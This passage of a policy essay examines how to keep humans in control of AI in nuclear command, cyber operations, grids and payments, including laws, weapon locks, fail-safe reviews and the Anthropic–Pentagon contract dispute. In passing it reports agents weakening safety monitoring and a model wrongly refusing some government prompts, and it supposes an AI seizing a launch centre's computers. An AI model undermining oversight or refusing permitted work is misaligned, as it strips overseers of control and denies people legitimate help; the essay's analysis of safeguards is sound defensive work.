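Neither country could check the other's list, and both would leave out anything that showed an attacker where to strike. The exchange would still be worthwhile, because a government has to settle its own policy before describing it to a rival. The Arms Control Association would go further, with a binding pledge backed by reporting and audits. Reports seem achievable, but Lin's objection would apply to audits of software.

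Sisson and Jiang also want limits on cyberattacks. Sisson proposes that only humans may start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems and add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. These limits could prevent more accidents than another statement about launch decisions, because militaries have reasons to automate cyber operations, and an intrusion into a warning system could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

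They would also be harder to keep. The victim might detect the intrusion but struggle to tell whether a person had ordered it. A promise that only people start such attacks could even make an accident more dangerous, because a victim that believed the promise would be more likely to mistake a runaway program for a deliberate attack.

The attacker would then need a quick way to explain. Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, which one government could use to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a good precedent. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and of signs of interference with its warning systems, if these could lead to nuclear war. The agreement includes no inspections, but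 a country that has had an accident has a strong interest in reporting it before its rival reacts.

A hotline between Washington and Beijing would help only if both sides answered it, and Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman, of Johns Hopkins University, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days or longer. That is far too slow for a missile warning or an exchange between two automated cyber defences. The two countries could avoid this delay by agreeing on a few standard messages that a duty officer may send without waiting for approval.

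Even a message sent promptly might not persuade anyone, since a deliberate attacker also has reason to call the attack an accident. The message would be more believable if the sender stopped the attack at once and helped the victim find and remove the program.

Neither China nor the United States had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September. China would have a clear office to study them, because the same department of its foreign ministry handles AI and nuclear arms control. In Washington, the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for the subject.

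## Can a government or company bind itself at home?

A government can inspect its own launch software, though not a rival's. It can also put locks on its weapons and pass laws about who may launch them. Companies that sell it AI can set terms for how it uses their products. These measures differ mainly in who could enforce them and whether they restrain the country's leaders.

### Laws

In Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons must require "positive human actions", as quoted by the Arms Control Association. These are things a person has to do, such as turning a key. The section therefore protects the execute stage, which the Lima sentence left out. Congress assumed that the president decides, and did not require a person to check the warnings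 and advice the president relies on.

Section 1638 contains no ban, penalty or duty to report. American courts seldom find enforceable duties in a statement of policy. In 1981 the Supreme Court called general language in a disability law "too thin a reed" to support the obligations that lower courts had read into it. If the Pentagon replaced its missile crews with software, probably nobody could use section 1638 to stop it in court. Congress could question officials and refuse to fund the software, but it could do both without section 1638.

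Joe Biden had already given federal agencies a stricter rule. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) describes an October 2024 framework that banned several uses of AI, including removing the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. Agencies could apply for waivers from other parts of the framework but not from its bans. However, only the president and his staff could enforce this rule, and any later president could withdraw it.

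Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2023. It would have used Congress's control of federal spending to ban funding for the use of an autonomous weapon without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or choose targets for one. The sponsors defined this as human control over the targets and the time, place and manner of use. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

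A spending ban is stronger than a statement of policy because officials who break it risk their jobs and, if they do so knowingly, a fine or up to two years in prison. But apparently nobody has ever gone to prison for this offence, and the prosecutors work for the president, who may have ordered the spending. An investigation after a nuclear launch would be of little use anyway. The ban would have most of its effect earlier, because automating a launch takes years of contracts and budgets, and any of the officials involved could refuse to sign. However, the 2023 bill covered only the use of an automated launch system, so the Pentagon could still have developed one.

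A more recent bill, Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act of March 2026, would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to launch a nuclear weapon and would also restrict autonomous weapons that kill without a person's authorisation. Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, wants Congress to build on her proposal. He would require AI systems to give a commander a readable explanation of each recommendation before the commander acts on it, and he would keep AI out of nuclear command entirely. Excluding AI from nuclear command would be a simple rule to state, but it would also ban fairly safe uses, such as software that detects failing sensors.

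The EU's AI Act is easier to enforce than any of these, but it does not apply to military systems. It covers AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. The maker must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The company that uses it must assign people with the training and authority to oversee it. National regulators can fine either company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

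A grid operator could comply by keeping a person on the loop. The same article of the Act does reserve a decision for humans when AI identifies people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control. So European lawmakers knew how to require human approval and chose not to for electricity. That was sensible for relays and five-minute dispatch, but less so for deciding which district loses power. The Act may not cover ordinary dispatch software, because its entry for electricity is limited to safety components, which protect the infrastructure rather than run it. The Act does not list payment settlement.

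| Rule | Who could enforce it | Against whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 | Congress, through hearings and budgets | The Pentagon | In law, as a statement of policy |
| Biden's 2024 framework | The president | Federal agencies | A president can withdraw it |
| Block Nuclear Launch Act | Congress's auditors, the Pentagon's own discipline, prosecutors | Officials who spend the money | Lapsed in January 2025 |
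| Slotkin's bill | Mainly Congress | The Pentagon | Proposed in March 2026 |
| EU AI Act, on critical infrastructure | National regulators | Companies that make or use the AI | Applies from 2 December 2027 |

### Locks

A lock can stop people who would disobey a law. A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. Until somebody enters the right code, the arming circuit stays disconnected and the weapon cannot go off as designed. Newer versions disable the weapon after a few wrong codes. John F. Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied aircraft and missiles. American land-based missiles and submarines use coded locks outside the warhead.

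Authenticating the order keeps an honest crew from obeying a forged one. The unlocking code arrives only with the order, so the lock also stops a dishonest crew, a thief or a faulty program from firing without one. An AI system that had taken over every computer in a launch centre would still need to get that code from outside the centre. A system that had taken over the Pentagon's command centre might pass both checks.

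Locks can also conflict with the military's wish to be sure it can fire when ordered. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, claimed that until 1977 the Air Force kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Britain's submarine crews can reportedly launch without any code from London, partly because an enemy might destroy London first.

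The Arms Control Association suggests that the nuclear powers discuss automated "firebreaks" in their command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak would be harder to build than a lock, which only has to compare two numbers, because it would have to recognise which actions are escalatory, and experts often disagree about that. It would still be better than relying on instructions alone. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, which suggests that instructions restrain a model less reliably than a barrier it cannot pass.

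Engineers could use physical locks to reserve some of the slower decisions in a power grid for people. Many substations already have a switch that a worker can turn from remote to local control, so that commands sent over the network have no effect. A similar switch with a key could prevent an AI system from raising a line's safety limit, or from cutting off a district during a shortage, until an operator turned the key. Such a lock would not work for protective relays, which act too fast for a person to approve.

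A nuclear weapon with a jammed lock does nothing, which is almost always the safest result. A power grid has no equally safe state. A breaker that stays closed during a short circuit can let equipment burn, and one that stays open afterwards can leave a city dark. A lock for the grid would have to block dangerous commands without delaying protective ones, and it is not always possible to tell them apart in advance. For example, disconnecting customers usually protects a grid, but it could have worsened the high voltage in Spain in 2025.

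Large payments are better suited to locks, because a bank can often delay a payment for an hour without much harm. The bank could require two employees to digitally sign every payment above €1 million, each using a secret key that never leaves their smartcard. An AI system that controlled all the bank's servers still could not produce those signatures by itself.

It could change what the employees saw, however. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange that required several people to sign large transfers with hardware devices. The thieves tampered with the web page that the signers used, so that it showed a routine transfer while the signers approved a transaction that gave the thieves control of the wallet. The thieves did not have to break the devices. A device that shows the amount and the recipient on its own screen, in words the signer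 understands, gives much better protection because she can compare them with the original request.

### Reviews

Locks protect only against failures that their designers thought of, and nuclear fail-safe reviews are meant to find the others. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is an American group that works to reduce the dangers of nuclear weapons. Its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) describes these reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how well a country's nuclear and related systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

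*Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, reports that a US law required the defense secretary to charter such a review. The reviewers finished in 2024, and NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* records that Congress received a briefing. An earlier review under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, ended in 1992. In 1994 the government decided to put coded locks on all its nuclear weapons systems, including submarines, by 1997. Kirkpatrick's review may have contributed to that decision, although the end of the Cold War had also made the military less worried about a surprise attack.

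In September 2026 Isabelle Williams of NTI called for new reviews that cover AI. She thinks the debate about keeping a human in the loop is too narrow, because AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, all of which could shape a nuclear decision. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement stays central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. Williams warns that these assumptions may no longer hold. People who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

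A useful review would therefore need both kinds of expert. They could start with the briefing a president would receive in a crisis and trace each statement in it back to a sensor or an analyst, noting every AI system involved. They could then switch those systems off during an exercise to find out what officers no longer knew without them. They would also have to repeat the review after major software updates, because a review that ended in 2024 would not cover a model installed in 2026.

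The great advantage of these reviews is that no other country has to agree to them. In February, the European Leadership Network (2026) and its partners urged all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards, possibly through internal reviews, and noted that this needs no treaty or verification. The Rome Declaration, a July appeal by Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts, also called for fail-safe reviews, according to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*. A government can also show its own reviewers launch code that it would never show a foreign inspector.

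But reviewers can only recommend changes. The government usually chooses the reviewers, decides what they may see, and can keep their findings secret. A legislature can make a review harder to ignore by requiring it in law, receiving the full report, and asking officials a year later what they have changed. Interest in such reviews outside the United States is at an early stage. NTI and its partners have held workshops with officials and experts from Britain, China, France, India and Pakistan, but taking part does not commit those governments to a review.

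### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit what a government does with its AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, on terms that banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

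Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. This was a judgement about current technology, so Anthropic was not strictly reserving the decision for humans. The ban applied only to Claude, and the Pentagon could still have built autonomous weapons with other software.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise Hegseth would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a category Congress created to keep products at risk of sabotage out of sensitive systems. Hegseth also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The district court later noted that the two threats conflict, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national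 security and the second that it is essential to it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with it. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote about the latest draft contract to Amodei: "I think we are very close here".

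The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August the court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law about sabotage by an "adversary". The judge added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

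On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation 2–1. It relied on a 2018 law about the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the government needs. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" meant something deceptive and subversive, not the open enforcement of a contract.

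On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because, in three major cases since 2018, the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive. The second designation stands until a court rules otherwise.

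Anthropic had very little leverage even before it lost in Washington. Its limits existed only in the contract. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not change or switch off a model it had already delivered. It could withhold the next model, and this mattered because the appeals court said the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". But the Pentagon had other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the switch to them was nearly complete, about seven months after the break.

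Anthropic might have protected its limits better by training Claude to refuse such work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the American disease control agency, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. But training a military model to refuse would change how the product works, so under the appeals court's reading it would look even more like manipulation than a contract does. If that ruling stands, suppliers could face the most risk when they openly adopt the limits most likely to work.

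There is a good argument against leaving such limits to suppliers. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a vendor that can withhold vital technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could phone for permission when it wanted an exception. An executive with no public mandate and perhaps little knowledge of the facts would then have been approving a military operation.

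The objection is weaker against a limit that everyone knows in advance, because a general can plan around it or buy something else. It also leaves open who will restrain the officials. Judge Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The Pentagon would find it harder to avoid a limit that all the leading suppliers insisted on, but a law that applied to every supplier would be more reliable and more democratic than an agreement among competitors.

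### Safeguards that rulers resist

Torges describes three safeguards that armies could borrow from nuclear command as machines replace soldiers. Integrity of command means the force acts only on genuine orders. Containment limits how much of the force one compromised person or computer can control. Soundness of command is a check on the orders themselves. It can require more than one party to agree before the force is committed, or allow people lower in the chain of command to refuse an order on narrow grounds, such as illegality.

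| Safeguard | What it checks | Nuclear example | Example in a grid or bank | Does it restrain the person in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Whether the order is genuine | Coded locks and authenticated orders | A payment signature from the owner's own device | No |
| Containment | How much one bad order can affect | Crews that can fire only their own squadron's missiles | A daily limit on each account | Not if that person can command every part |
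| Soundness | Whether anyone should carry out the order | An officer's duty to refuse an illegal order | A second official who must agree before a district loses power | Yes |

Commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, which protect their control from hackers, rebels and faulty machines. Torges argues that they often resist soundness because it limits what they can do themselves, and soundness usually requires their agreement. Rules that reserve decisions for humans can also protect leaders' control without limiting how they use it. A rule that only the president may order a nuclear launch protects the president's authority from everyone else, including AI, but doesn't stop the president from giving a terrible order.

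Most of the laws about AI and nuclear launch share this gap. A president who personally chose the targets would have complied with the Block Nuclear Launch Act even if machines had done everything else. Section 1638 has no legal force, but it is slightly better because the people who perform its "positive human actions" can refuse. In the last weeks of Richard Nixon's presidency, in 1974, his defense secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House. He probably lacked the authority to do this, and the instruction could work only because the president needed people to carry out his orders. A program designed to carry out every authenticated order would have done so without checking with anyone.

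Markey and Lieu have also repeatedly proposed a bill that would bar the president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised such a strike. Congress has never passed it. Opponents worry that needing permission would make the president slower to act and less able to deter an enemy. This concern is serious under launch on warning but much weaker for a first strike, when the president usually chooses the timing.

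A second approver also adds another way for a justified order to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each official independently has a 10% chance of approving a bad order and a 10% chance of blocking or missing a good one.

| Who must approve | Chance that a bad order goes through | Chance that a good order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two officials | 1% | 19% |
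| Any two of three officials | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring approval from any two of three officials works better than relying on one, because no single person can approve a bad order or block a good one. The advantage shrinks if the three rely on the same AI briefing, and it can disappear if one person appoints all of them and can dismiss them. A president's own staff would therefore be a weak check. A better group might include a member chosen by the legislature, though reaching everyone quickly would then be harder.

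In a largely automated army, the lack of such a check could threaten the government itself. A general who wants to stage a coup today needs thousands of soldiers to follow him, but he would need far fewer people if drones obeyed any order that carried his code. A rule that only he may authorise a strike would stop a rogue AI system from using the drones, but it would leave them under one man's control. The army could divide the drones among commanders who answer to different authorities, or program the drones to refuse any attack inside the country without a judge's approval. The second measure would need a lock that the general could not remove by installing new software.

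The same problem arises with a switch that can disconnect the country's large data centres, because whoever controls it could threaten everyone who depends on them. One duty official could be allowed to disconnect a single site for a few hours, since waiting for a colleague might be more dangerous than letting one person act alone. Two other officials from separate institutions could have to agree before the site is kept off for longer or many sites are disconnected at once. The owner could also have a right to a quick court hearing.
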